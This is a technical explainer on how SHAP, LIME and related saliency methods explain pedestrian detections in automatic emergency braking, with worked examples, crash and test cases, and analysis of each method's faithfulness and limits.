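# SHAP and LIME for pedestrian detection and automatic braking: what they reveal and where they fail

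## From camera image to braking, and what an explanation is asked to show

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) are methods for explaining a machine-learning model's output. Both hide parts of the input and use the resulting changes in the output to score each part's contribution. For a photograph, the scores are usually shown as a heatmap laid over the image. LIME appeared in 2016 and SHAP in 2017, and *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) lists both among the most widely used explanation techniques.

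Researchers have applied these tools, and several closely related ones, to the camera systems that detect pedestrians for cars. One major use of such systems is automatic emergency braking (AEB), in which the car brakes on its own when a collision looks imminent. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that pedestrian AEB cuts the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but makes a negligible difference on dark roads. In night-time tests by the American motoring organisation AAA, impact avoidance rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025, according to the AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*, which still leaves many failures to explain.

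### One frame, step by step

If a pedestrian steps into the lane 25 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the car will reach her in 25 / 13.9 = 1.8 seconds at constant speed. Braking to a stop at 7 m/s² takes about 13.8 m (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration). That leaves about 11 m, or 0.8 seconds, for everything the software has to do before the brakes take effect.

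First, a neural network called the detector takes in the camera frame and returns many candidate boxes, each with a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Some detectors are systematically over- or underconfident, so a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that nine in ten such boxes contain a person. The software then drops every box that scores below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and a pedestrian's box scores 0.48, the software drops the box and the later steps receive no information about her.

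Several of the surviving boxes usually surround the same person. To find duplicates, the software computes the intersection over union (IoU) of two boxes, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall, one of them shifted 10 pixels sideways, share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so their IoU is 0.6. A routine called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest confidence and deletes any other whose IoU with it exceeds a limit, often around 0.5. When two people walk close together, the routine can delete one person's box as a duplicate of the other's. Testers also use IoU. They count a box as correct if its IoU with a human-drawn box is high enough, and a pedestrian with no correct box as a missed detection.

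One frame is rarely enough to act on, so a tracker links boxes from successive frames into a single moving object. This filters out one-frame false alarms and yields a velocity, but it adds a delay. The racing-car system in *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) accepts a new object only 150 milliseconds after first detecting it, once enough detections match. The simulated braking system in *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (2019) has a tracking delay of 200 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.1 m and 2.8 m during those delays, out of the 11 m available.

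A single camera does not measure distance directly, so the software may infer it from the height of the detection box. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 m tall who fills 68 pixels of the image is 1,000 × 1.7 / 68 = 25 m away. If the detector draws the box 7 pixels too short, the estimate becomes 28 m and the time to collision rises from 1.8 to 2.0 seconds. A small error in the box therefore carries over into the braking decision, even when the detector's confidence is high. Many cars add radar, which measures range and closing speed directly.

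Finally, something has to order the braking. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a radar-and-camera prototype with a very short rule. The car brakes if three conditions hold together:

- a camera score for one patch of the image reaches a threshold;
- the object is between 3 and 25 m away;
- the time to collision, minus one second, is below 2.5 seconds.

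In the example, the distance is 25 m and the adjusted time is 0.8 seconds, so the car brakes as long as the camera score is high enough. At 50 km/h, the time condition already holds from about 49 m out. The car therefore brakes at 25 m rather than at 30 m because of the range limit, which nothing in the camera image would reveal.

Other rules account for where the pedestrian is heading. The 2019 algorithm predicts a range of possible future positions for each pedestrian and computes what fraction of them overlap with the car's future positions. It triggers an emergency stop if the resulting risk passes a threshold.

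### Three designs, three answers to "why did it brake?"

In the prototype above, a detector feeds fixed rules. The last step needs no explanation tool because the log contains the confidence, the distance and the time to collision, and anyone can check them against the rule. The log doesn't show why the detector gave a particular box that confidence, and applying SHAP or LIME to the image could help explain it.

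A second design keeps the detector but replaces the rules with a learned planner, which chooses the vehicle's path and speed. *PlanT* (2022) presents one such planner, a neural network that imitates an expert driver and takes in a compact list of objects rather than pixels. The paper also combines the planner with an off-the-shelf perception module so that the full system can drive from sensor data. Explaining why this system braked means answering two questions. The first is which object on the list influenced the planner, and the natural units for that explanation are objects ("the pedestrian on the left", "the van"). The second is why the detector put that object on the list, which requires an explanation over pixels. Even an entirely correct heatmap for the detector doesn't show whether the planner braked for the pedestrian or for the van.

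In the third design, a single network maps the camera image to control commands. This is usually called "end-to-end" driving, though *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the term as overloaded. In the narrow sense, it covers networks like PilotNet, which learned to steer from camera images and human demonstrations. In the wider sense, it also covers systems like UniAD, which has recognisable parts for detection, tracking and prediction but organises them all around the final plan. For the narrow kind, an explanation has to relate the pixels directly to the brake command. It might highlight the pedestrian, or the brake lights of the car in front.

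End-to-end systems can still display bounding boxes. Some of them learn object detection as an auxiliary task alongside driving, as *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes. Depending on the architecture, the brake command may not depend on the displayed box, in which case explaining the box would show how the network detects objects but not why the car brakes.

*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes the trade-off between separate modules and a single network. Modules make it easier to find where an error began, but each can pass its errors to the next. A single network optimises everything for the final task but loses the intermediate points an engineer could inspect. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that end-to-end learning is displacing modular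 systems as the dominant engineering and commercial strategy. That is partly a forecast, and production cars can combine the two designs. NVIDIA, which supplies driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, describes an end-to-end stack for the core driving with a classical safety stack running in parallel. An investigator examining such a car first has to find out which stack braked.

### What makes an explanation good

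SHAP and LIME give post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure produces after the model has been trained. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, point out that this procedure doesn't change the model, but its explanation may not reflect how the model actually reached its prediction. Both methods produce feature attributions, which assign each part of the input a number for its contribution to one output. When the input is an image, a feature attribution drawn as a heatmap is called a saliency map.

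Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model uses. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) gives a usable definition for saliency maps: the map should mark all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. Plausibility is how sensible the explanation looks to a person. An explanation can easily have one without the other, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a detector was trained on pictures in which most pedestrians were on zebra crossings, and it now detects a woman on a crossing with a confidence of 0.90. Covering her with a grey patch lowers the confidence to 0.80, while covering only the stripes around her lowers it to 0.30. The detector is mostly using the stripes as a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the object itself. An explanation tool that always draws a warm blob in the middle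 of the box would highlight the woman's chest, which would look right to a reviewer. But it would produce the same heatmap for a detector that relied on her outline, so the heatmap doesn't show which features this detector uses. A faithful heatmap would put most of the heat on the stripes, which would look like a mistake. A reviewer who preferred the blob would therefore approve a detector that may well miss the same woman on a road without stripes.

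SHAP and LIME query the model, so they are much less crude than the blob. But the blob would still do very well on some real tests, such as the energy-based pointing game, which measures how much of a heatmap's heat lies inside a human-drawn box. *Towards Better Explanations for Object Detection* (2023) presents a related method, D-CLOSE, and evaluates it partly with this score. The paper rightly classes the score as a measure of plausibility, and tests faithfulness separately by removing or restoring the pixels ranked highest. *EvalAttAI* (2023) also warns that heat falling neatly on the object convinces people but may misrepresent the features the model uses.

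The distinction owes much to Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which is about language models, though most of its argument also applies to images. They hold that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who already understood the model would not need one. Human ratings and human-drawn labels therefore measure only plausibility. They also think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when the consequences are serious. Since any explanation simplifies and will be wrong somewhere, they suggest asking whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input.

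How well human intuition can substitute for a faithfulness test seems to depend on the task. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) compared saliency maps with maps of human attention. For image classification, the human maps were less faithful to the model than the computed ones. For two object detectors, YOLOv5s and Faster R-CNN, people who knew nothing about the detectors produced more faithful maps than the existing saliency methods did. The paper suggests that detectors may extract information much as people do. The result also reflects badly on the saliency methods, but the comparison centred on the Grad-CAM family, which uses the network's internal gradients, so the result doesn't transfer directly to SHAP or LIME.

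Stability is how little an explanation changes when someone recomputes it, or when the input changes slightly. Recomputing matters because LIME draws random samples; *OptiLIME* (2020) calls explanations stable if repeated runs under the same conditions agree statistically. For changed inputs, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, propose a measure. Write e(x) for the explanation of input x, and search among all inputs x′ within a small distance of x for the largest value of

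‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖.

A large value means that a tiny change in the image can produce a very different explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also ask whether an explanation should be stable when the model itself is not. An engineer debugging an erratic detector may want the explanation to be erratic too. Stability alone also proves little, since the blob is about as stable as its box.

### The questions engineers and investigators bring

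An engineer with a new detector wants to know whether it responded to the person or to the surroundings. Feature attribution suits this question best, because the answer concerns one model, one image and one output. The map must still be faithful, for the reasons above, and one image is weak evidence of how the detector usually behaves. If the map highlights the crosswalk stripes in one image, the engineer has reason to investigate, but it would take the same pattern across several hundred images to show that the detector tends to rely on them.

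The engineer also wants to know what would make the detector miss the person, which is harder to answer because it concerns images that don't exist yet. IIHS found a real case when it drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing a dark test track, varying the dummy's clothing and the lighting. The Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 did not slow at all when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, similar to the pattern on road workers' clothing. The Subaru Forester stopped in every trial but one. Lighting also had odd effects. With the dummy in white, the CR-V did not slow without road lighting, but cut its speed by 95% at 10 lux and only 62% at 20 lux.

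IIHS says it's not clear why the Honda and Mazda systems struggled. A track test measures the car's speed, so it can't show whether the detector returned no box, the tracker lost the dummy, or a rule prevented braking. Someone with access to the software could try SHAP or LIME on the recorded frames, but both tools explain a score, and there may be none if the detector returned no box. The engineer would then have to examine weak candidates below the detection threshold, or explain successful frames and guess from them why others failed. If the explanation highlights the legs, for example, the engineer could hypothesize that hidden legs cause missed detections, but would need new images to confirm it.

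After a crash, investigators ask why the car braked or failed to brake. Atakishiyev and colleagues discuss this question through the "Molly problem", a thought experiment in which an unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl called Molly with no witnesses. They propose that logging an explanation with each action could help investigators reconstruct the cause.

The death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how much of the explanation for a braking failure can lie outside the camera image. She was pushing a bicycle across the road when an Uber test vehicle with lidar, radar and cameras struck her. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found from the vehicle's data that radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and that the system classified her as a vehicle. The label then switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and never became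 "pedestrian". Each time the label changed, the software discarded her tracking history, so it kept failing to predict that she was crossing into the car's lane. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but then delayed braking for one second because Uber's developers had built in a pause to guard against false alarms. After the pause the system still did not brake hard, because it was designed to brake fully only when it could avoid the collision.

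The car's factory-fitted AEB was off while Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's post-crash simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory system braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement. A perfectly faithful heatmap of the last camera frames might have helped explain how the system labelled her. But the discarded tracking history and the one-second pause came from the software's rules, and the NTSB found them by reading the logs and the design.

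## How LIME and SHAP explain a pedestrian detection

LIME and SHAP each explain one number at a time. An image classifier outputs such a number, for instance the probability that a photograph contains a guitar. A detector instead outputs a list of boxes, which can change whenever part of the image is removed. To explain why a detector found a pedestrian with either method, the user must first reduce that detection to a single number that software can compute for each altered copy of the frame.

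### From a box to a target score

Call the box under explanation the target. For each altered copy, the software compares every box the detector returns with the target, multiplies the overlap (IoU) by the confidence, and keeps the largest product:

f(x) = max over returned boxes of [ IoU(box, target) × confidence(box) ]

The result is the target score. Suppose a grey patch covers a woman's torso, and the detector returns two boxes. One surrounds her head and shoulders, with an IoU of 0.30 and a confidence of 0.70. The other surrounds a man beside her, with an IoU of 0.05 and a confidence of 0.95. The products are 0.21 and about 0.05, so the target score is the larger, 0.21. Without the overlap factor, the man's box would have set the target score at 0.95, and the woman's torso would have seemed irrelevant. On the unaltered frame, her box overlaps the target perfectly, so the target score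 equals the box's confidence. This value is called the detection strength, written f0.

*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) introduced a score of this kind for its method, D-RISE. The paper points out that a tester can also draw a box around a pedestrian the detector missed and track the score for that box, provided the detector produces at least weak candidates there in some of the altered copies. Kuroki and Yamasaki (2023), in *BSED*, tried this on a person whom the detector YOLOv5s had missed. Their map showed that the background lowered the score, and when they blacked out some of the pixels that lowered it most, the detector found the person. This is only one image, but a result like this could help an engineer investigate a missed detection.

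The explanation also depends on whether the software reads the boxes before or after confidence filtering. If it reads only the boxes that pass a threshold of 0.5, for example, the target score drops to zero when the confidence falls from 0.51 to 0.49, and all differences below the threshold are lost. Including the weaker candidates preserves those differences.

### LIME, step by step

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME for classifiers of any kind, including text classifiers. Applied to an image and a target score, it works like this:

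1. The software divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. It makes many altered copies. For each copy it picks at random how many superpixels to keep and which ones, and greys out the rest. A row of ones and zeros, z′, records which superpixels remain visible. The visible set is a coalition.
3. It runs the detector on every copy and computes the target score f(z).
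4. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original image: π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²). The user chooses the width σ.
5. It fits a linear model, g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + …, by choosing the coefficients that make the weighted squared error, Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]², as small as possible.

The coefficients form the explanation, so a large positive w₇ means that showing superpixel 7 tends to raise the target score in copies resembling the original. To keep the explanation readable, LIME allows at most K superpixels to have nonzero coefficients. It first selects these superpixels with Lasso, a regression that penalises large coefficients and sets most of them to zero, and then refits their coefficients by ordinary least squares. Ribeiro and colleagues used K = 10 for their image examples.

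The segmentation in step 1 limits what LIME can explain. LIME segments the image with Quick-Shift by default, and *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) calls the segmentation crucial to the explanation. If one superpixel covers both a pedestrian's dark coat and the shadow behind her, LIME can only give the two a single shared weight. The explanation can also change if step 2 uses a fill value other than grey.

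Ribeiro and colleagues name two weaknesses of LIME. The first is that some behaviour doesn't depend on the presence or absence of patches. For example, no set of superpixels can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Similarly, the Honda whose braking varied oddly with the lighting in the IIHS tests may have been reacting to the light across the whole scene, and hiding patches of one frame wouldn't reveal that. The second weakness is that a model may be strongly non-linear even close to the original image, in which case no linear fit is faithful. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the sampled scores and reporting that figure to the user.

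### A pedestrian in three parts

In an invented example, the three superpixels are a pedestrian's head, torso and legs. The software shows or hides each one and always leaves the background visible. With only three superpixels, a reader can check every coalition by hand.

| Visible parts | Target score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.05 |
| head | 0.20 |
| torso | 0.30 |
| legs | 0.10 |
| head and torso | 0.75 |
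| head and legs | 0.30 |
| torso and legs | 0.45 |
| all three (f0) | 0.85 |

In a linear fit that gives all eight copies equal weight, a part's coefficient is the mean score of the four copies that show it minus the mean score of the four that hide it. For the head, that is 0.525 − 0.225 = 0.300. The torso gets 0.425 and the legs 0.100.

LIME would give more weight to the copies closest to the original. If D is the straight-line distance between a copy's row of ones and zeros and the original's, D² is the number of hidden parts. With σ set so that each hidden part halves a copy's weight, the coefficients become 0.339, 0.472 and 0.106. The line now predicts 0.83 for the full pedestrian, which is closer to the true score of 0.85 than the equal-weight fit's 0.79. It does worse far from the original, predicting −0.09 when all three parts are hidden and the true score is 0.05. All three coefficients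 rose although the detector did not change, so a LIME coefficient means little without the σ used to compute it.

A limit of K = 2 would remove the legs from the explanation altogether.

### SHAP and the Shapley value

SHAP replaces LIME's choice of weights with a rule from cooperative game theory called the Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of joint work among the participants. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied it to the inputs of a model.

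The idea is to reveal the parts one at a time and note how much each adds to the target score on arrival. The amount depends on what is already visible, so the method averages over every possible order. Three parts have six orders. The head adds 0.15 when it comes first, which happens in two of them. It adds 0.45 when it follows the torso alone, 0.20 when it follows the legs alone, and 0.40 in the two orders where it comes last. Its Shapley value is therefore

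(0.15 + 0.15 + 0.45 + 0.20 + 0.40 + 0.40) / 6 = 0.292.

The same sum gives 0.417 for the torso and 0.092 for the legs. In general, for part i out of M parts,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

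The three values add up to 0.80, which is the full score of 0.85 minus the 0.05 that remains with every part hidden. This is the first of three properties, often called axioms, that Lundberg and Lee require of an explanation:

- Local accuracy: the base value and the parts' numbers add up exactly to the model's output for the original input.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the original input gets zero.
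- Consistency: if the model changes so that a part adds at least as much as before in every coalition, that part's number does not fall.

They prove that among explanations that give each part one number and add them up, only the Shapley values have all three properties. The linear fits above lack the first property. With equal weights, for example, the coefficients sum to 0.825, and the fit misses the full score by 0.06.

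Lundberg and Lee also compared the values with how study participants thought credit should be divided. In one story, three men earn a shared sum based on the highest number of questions any one of them answers correctly. They answer five, four and zero, so they earn $5 together. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, because the first two men split the first $4 equally and the first man alone earns the last dollar. SHAP matched the participants' answers much more closely than the other methods tested. This supports the plausibility of the division but is little evidence of faithfulness to a neural network.

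### KernelSHAP: the same values from a weighted fit

The two methods turn out to be closely related. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's linear fit produces the Shapley values if it drops the limit on the number of coefficients and weights each copy by

π(s) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ],

where s is the number of visible parts and C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. This version is KernelSHAP. For s = 0 and s = M the denominator is zero and the weight infinite, which forces the line to pass exactly through the scores of the empty and the full image.

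With M = 3, the other six coalitions all get a weight of 2 / (3 × 1 × 2) = 1/3, so this fit differs from the equal-weight fit only in the two points it must match exactly. Averaging what each part adds when it comes first and when it comes last gives 0.275 for the head, 0.400 for the torso and 0.075 for the legs, a total of 0.75. The total has to be 0.80, and least squares spreads the missing 0.05 equally, adding about 0.017 to each part. The results are 0.292, 0.417 and 0.092, as before.

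With more parts, KernelSHAP's weights differ sharply from LIME's. LIME gives weight mainly to nearly complete images, while KernelSHAP gives just as much to nearly empty ones, in which a detector may find nothing. For 50 superpixels, KernelSHAP gives a weight of 0.02 to each copy with only one superpixel visible or only one hidden, and about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ to each copy with 25 visible. Far more copies have 25 visible, but their weights add up to only 0.08, compared with 1 for all the copies with one visible.

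### Two ways the numbers can mislead

Suppose the engineer only wants to know whether the pedestrian's box passes a threshold of 0.5. The output is then 1 if the target score exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. In the table, only "head and torso" and "all three" give an output of 1. The Shapley values for this output are 0.5 for the head, 0.5 for the torso and 0 for the legs.

| Explanation | Head | Torso | Legs | Sum |
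|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of the score | 0.292 | 0.417 | 0.092 | 0.800 |
| Linear fit, equal weights | 0.300 | 0.425 | 0.100 | 0.825 |
| Linear fit, closer copies weighted more | 0.339 | 0.472 | 0.106 | 0.917 |
| Shapley values of "above 0.5, yes or no" | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

The torso ranks above the head in the first three rows and ties with it in the last, where the legs contribute nothing. Both sets of Shapley values are exact and describe the same detector on the same image, but one set explains the detector's score and the other its yes-or-no output. Readers need to know which output a heatmap explains, and the label "SHAP" alone doesn't tell them. The yes-or-no output is closer to what a braking rule receives, while the score shows how near the detection came to failing.

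A single number for each part also hides how much this detector relies on seeing the head and torso together. Starting from a score of 0.05, the head alone adds 0.15 and the torso alone adds 0.25. If these effects added up, the two together would bring the score to 0.45, but the table gives 0.75. The extra 0.30 comes from combining them. Shapley values split it between the head and the torso, so readers can't distinguish it from what each part contributes alone.

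An engineer comparing heatmaps would have no reason to expect two detectors with the same heatmap to react differently when part of a pedestrian is hidden, but they can, and this could matter on the road. Suppose a second detector has the same baseline of 0.05 and the same Shapley values of 0.292, 0.417 and 0.092, but each body part contributes independently to its score. Its heatmap would be identical to the first detector's. If the mirror of a parked van hid the pedestrian's head, the second detector would score 0.05 + 0.417 + 0.092 = 0.56 and keep her box, whereas the first would score 0.45 and lose it.

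The fit check that Ribeiro and colleagues recommend does not reveal the problem here either. The equal-weight line accounts for 94% of the variation among the eight scores, which most people would call a good fit. The direct test is to compare four copies, showing neither part, only the first, only the second, and both. With 50 superpixels, there are 1,225 pairs to test this way, not counting groups of three.

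### Why the software has to sample

Each additional superpixel doubles the number of coalitions. Three superpixels have 8 coalitions, ten have 1,024, and fifty have 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. A detector that took 10 milliseconds per frame would need more than 350,000 years to process them all. SHAP's *Exact explainer* documents a routine that lists every coalition, with a running time that grows as 2ᴹ, where M is the number of features (here, superpixels). The routine is practical for small tables of data but not for an image cut into 50 superpixels.

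LIME and KernelSHAP therefore test a random sample of coalitions. Five thousand copies cover about four in every trillion, and two runs with different samples can give different results. In experiments on decision trees, Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP came close to the true Shapley values with fewer model runs than earlier sampling methods.

Other variants of SHAP save computation in other ways, and they do not all compute the same quantity.

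Partition SHAP arranges the parts in a hierarchy and gives credit first to groups and then to the members of each group. According to SHAP's documentation, with a balanced hierarchy the computation needed for an exact answer grows only with the square of the number of parts. But the method ignores orders that split a group. If the head and torso form a group in the example, only four of the six orders count, and the values become 0.300, 0.425 and 0.075. The documentation calls the results Owen values, after a variant of the Shapley value for players in groups. A contributor writing on GitHub argues that they are Winter values, which allow for several levels of grouping. Either way, "SHAP values" reported from this routine are not ordinary Shapley values.

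SHAP's Gradient variant uses the network's gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel. It builds on integrated gradients, a method that adds up those responses along a path from a reference image to the real one. According to SHAP's documentation, it draws its reference images from a background dataset and averages over them.

Deep SHAP passes credit backwards through the network layer by layer, combining exact SHAP values for simple components into approximate values for the whole network. It assumes that the inputs are independent and that a linear approximation is accurate enough.

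Gradient and Deep SHAP need access to the network's internals, which outside investigators may not have. LIME, KernelSHAP and Partition SHAP need only inputs and outputs, so they apply equally to both main families of detectors. *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025) distinguishes two-stage models such as Faster R-CNN, which propose regions and then classify them, from single-stage models such as YOLO, which predict boxes and labels in one pass. According to Petsiuk and colleagues, gradient methods also have no output to start from when the detector draws no box around a pedestrian.

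### LIME for detectors: SODEx and Det-LIME

E2X, a 2018 framework for the single-stage detector SSD, was an early attempt to apply these tools to detectors. According to *DExT* (2022), E2X approximated SHAP values with several methods, including LIME, and used the results to study errors such as missed objects.

*Surrogate Object Detection Explainer (SODEx) with YOLOv4 and LIME* (2021) uses a simpler method that leaves LIME unchanged and wraps the detector in a small function that behaves like a classifier. For each altered copy of the image, the function looks for boxes that have the same label as the target and an IoU with it above 0.4. It returns the class score of the box with the highest overlap, or zero if no box qualifies. LIME then explains that score.

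The paper applied SODEx to a YOLOv4 detector retrained to find people in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. In the 200 highest-scoring detections, arms and legs often seemed to matter most, and heads and faces less. On average, pixels inside the bounding box mattered more than those outside it. Each image had to contain at least one person filling between one third and two thirds of the frame, so the results don't readily apply to a pedestrian 68 pixels tall at the far end of a street.

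SODEx uses overlap only to find the right box, and its score does not measure how far the box has shifted. LIME itself can account for the shift, because it explains whatever number the user supplies, and that number can include the overlap. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) therefore makes too broad a claim when it says that LIME cannot address where a detector places a box.

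Det-LIME is an example. Zhou, Johnston and Bent (2026), in *Det-LIME*, score each matching box as

min(confidence, 0.95) × (0.7 + 0.3 × IoU).

The software multiplies each detection's score by a weight and adds up the results, so a single linear fit covers all the animals in a picture. The cap of 0.95 stops one very confident detection from dominating, and the constants come from pilot runs. The paper used aerial images of harbour seals and penguins and included no tests on pedestrians.

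The choice of formula matters for braking. Suppose hiding a pedestrian's legs leaves the confidence at 0.90 but makes the detector draw the box 30% too short, so its IoU with the original box is 0.70.

| Target score | Whole pedestrian | Legs hidden | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU × confidence | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Det-LIME | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| SODEx | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The legs had no effect on SODEx's score. But a car that infers distance from the height of the box would now place a pedestrian 25 m away at almost 36 m. It would not brake under the prototype's rule described earlier, which ignores anything beyond 25 m.

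Another step in Det-LIME is harder to defend for road safety. After the linear fit, it multiplies each superpixel's coefficient by the fraction of the superpixel that lies inside the detection box, and then by a factor that decreases with distance from the centre of the box. A superpixel entirely outside the box therefore always gets a value of zero. For the detector that relied on zebra stripes in the earlier example, the map would leave out the stripes beyond the box, however strongly they had influenced the score. The published formula is also ambiguous. Read literally, it gives every pixel the maximum over all superpixels, which would draw a smooth blob around the centre of each box. But the paper describes some of its maps as hottest on ice beside a seal, which suggests that the software uses the value of each pixel's own superpixel instead.

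This step also complicates the reported results. On the seal images, the hottest pixel fell inside a labelled box for 92% of detections with Det-LIME and 18% with ordinary LIME. When Zhou and colleagues restricted the comparison to the objects that ordinary LIME had selected, the figures were 96% and 25%. Multiplying a map by closeness to the box centre gives it an advantage on this measure, as with the warm blob described earlier. Zhou and colleagues did not test the components separately, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the new score and how much from the multiplication. Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025) had already reported the same 92% for their adapted version of LIME in *On Thin Ice*, so the seal figures do not independently confirm earlier work.

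Zhou and colleagues caution that the heatmap does not show relationships among regions. A strong response on the ice may mean the detector uses the ice together with the seal's outline, as with the head and torso above.

### BSED: Shapley values for a detection

Kuroki and Yamasaki's BSED (Baseline Shapley-based Explainable Detector) approximates Shapley values for the target score, which is overlap times class score. It divides the image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels and blacks out random sets of them.

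The Shapley value averages a part's contribution over all coalition sizes. A part contributes similar amounts to coalitions of similar size, so BSED samples only a few sizes. Its standard setting uses 6,000 random masks and four layers, in which 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image stays visible. Within each layer, BSED takes the mean target score of the copies that show a patch and subtracts the mean of the copies that hide it. It then averages these differences over the layers and spreads the result evenly over the patch's pixels.

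The approximation can be close, as the three-part pedestrian shows. With each part visible with a probability of 20%, then 40%, 60% and 80%, and no sampling error, the recipe gives 0.295 for the head, 0.420 for the torso and 0.095 for the legs. These add up to 0.81 instead of 0.80. A single layer at 50% would give the same values as the equal-weight linear fit, which add up to 0.825.

The gap is much wider on real images. Kuroki and Yamasaki compared the sum of the values BSED assigned to all the pixels with the target score of the whole image, for detections by YOLOv5s on a tenth of COCO's validation images. The average difference fell from 0.51 with one layer to 0.30 with two and 0.18 with four. Since a target score cannot exceed 1, an average error of 0.18 is still large enough that BSED's values are not an exact account of where the score came from.

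They also report that patches with no effect on the score receive an average attribution of about 0.0000014 with BSED, against 0.33 with D-RISE. Much of that difference arises because BSED divides at most about 1 point among a few hundred thousand pixels, so even an average pixel gets only a few millionths.

BSED does add a sign, marking regions that lower the target score as well as those that raise it. That is how it could point to the background in the case of the missed person.

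### D-RISE: a relative that averages masks

Like LIME and SHAP, D-RISE hides parts of the image and tracks how a target score changes, but it does not fit a linear model or compute Shapley values. It extends RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) designed for classifiers. Many studies of detectors use D-RISE in place of LIME or SHAP, so it helps to know what its heatmaps mean.

D-RISE has no superpixels. It draws a coarse grid, typically 16 by 16, and switches each cell on or off with equal probability. It then enlarges the grid to the size of the image, with soft edges and a random shift, so that the cell borders fall in different places each time. In most of their visual experiments, Petsiuk and colleagues used 5,000 such masks. The detector runs on every masked image, and the saliency map is the sum of all the masks, each multiplied by its target score:

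H = Σ f(masked image) × mask

The factors in their target score are the IoU and the similarity between the two boxes' lists of class probabilities. For detectors that report it, the score has a third factor, objectness, which is the estimated probability that the box contains an object of any kind.

The second factor can be higher than the probability the detector gives to pedestrian. Suppose a box has a probability of 0.6 for pedestrian, 0.3 for cyclist and 0.1 for everything else. Its cosine similarity to a box with a pedestrian probability of 1 is 0.88. Kuroki and Yamasaki use the pedestrian probability, 0.6, instead, partly to keep unrelated classes from affecting the result.

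The larger difference from LIME and SHAP is that D-RISE never subtracts the scores of copies in which a part is hidden. In the three-part example, it averages the scores of the copies that show each part, which gives 0.525 for the head, 0.588 for the torso and 0.425 for the legs. A patch of sky with no influence on the detector would get 0.375, the average of all eight scores. The order is the same as with the other methods, but the legs look almost as important as the head, and the sky also looks important until someone rescales the colours. A D-RISE map therefore shows which regions matter more than others, but not what share of the detection strength each one contributes.

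Unlike Det-LIME, D-RISE keeps the area around the box in the map, and some of Petsiuk and colleagues' clearest findings came from that area. Their detectors used ski poles to find skis and a tap outside the box to locate a sink.

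## What can be proved about LIME and SHAP

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so its coefficients vary from run to run. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) derives the values that the coefficients approach as the number of copies grows.

### Where LIME's coefficients settle

Garreau and Mardaoui analysed the default settings of LIME's image software, which differ a little from the 2016 description. The software makes 1,000 copies of the image. In each copy, it hides each superpixel with probability one half by filling it with its own mean colour. It then weights the copies with a kernel of width ν = 0.25 and fits a linear model by ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients slightly. In their proof, Garreau and Mardaoui ignore this shrinkage and any limit on the number of superpixels in the explanation. They also assume that the model's output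 is bounded, which is true of a target score between 0 and 1.

Under these assumptions, the coefficients converge to fixed values. For d superpixels, they lie within ε of those values with probability 1 − η once the number of copies n is at least of the order of

d⁷ × e^(4/ν²) × ln(8d/η) / ε².

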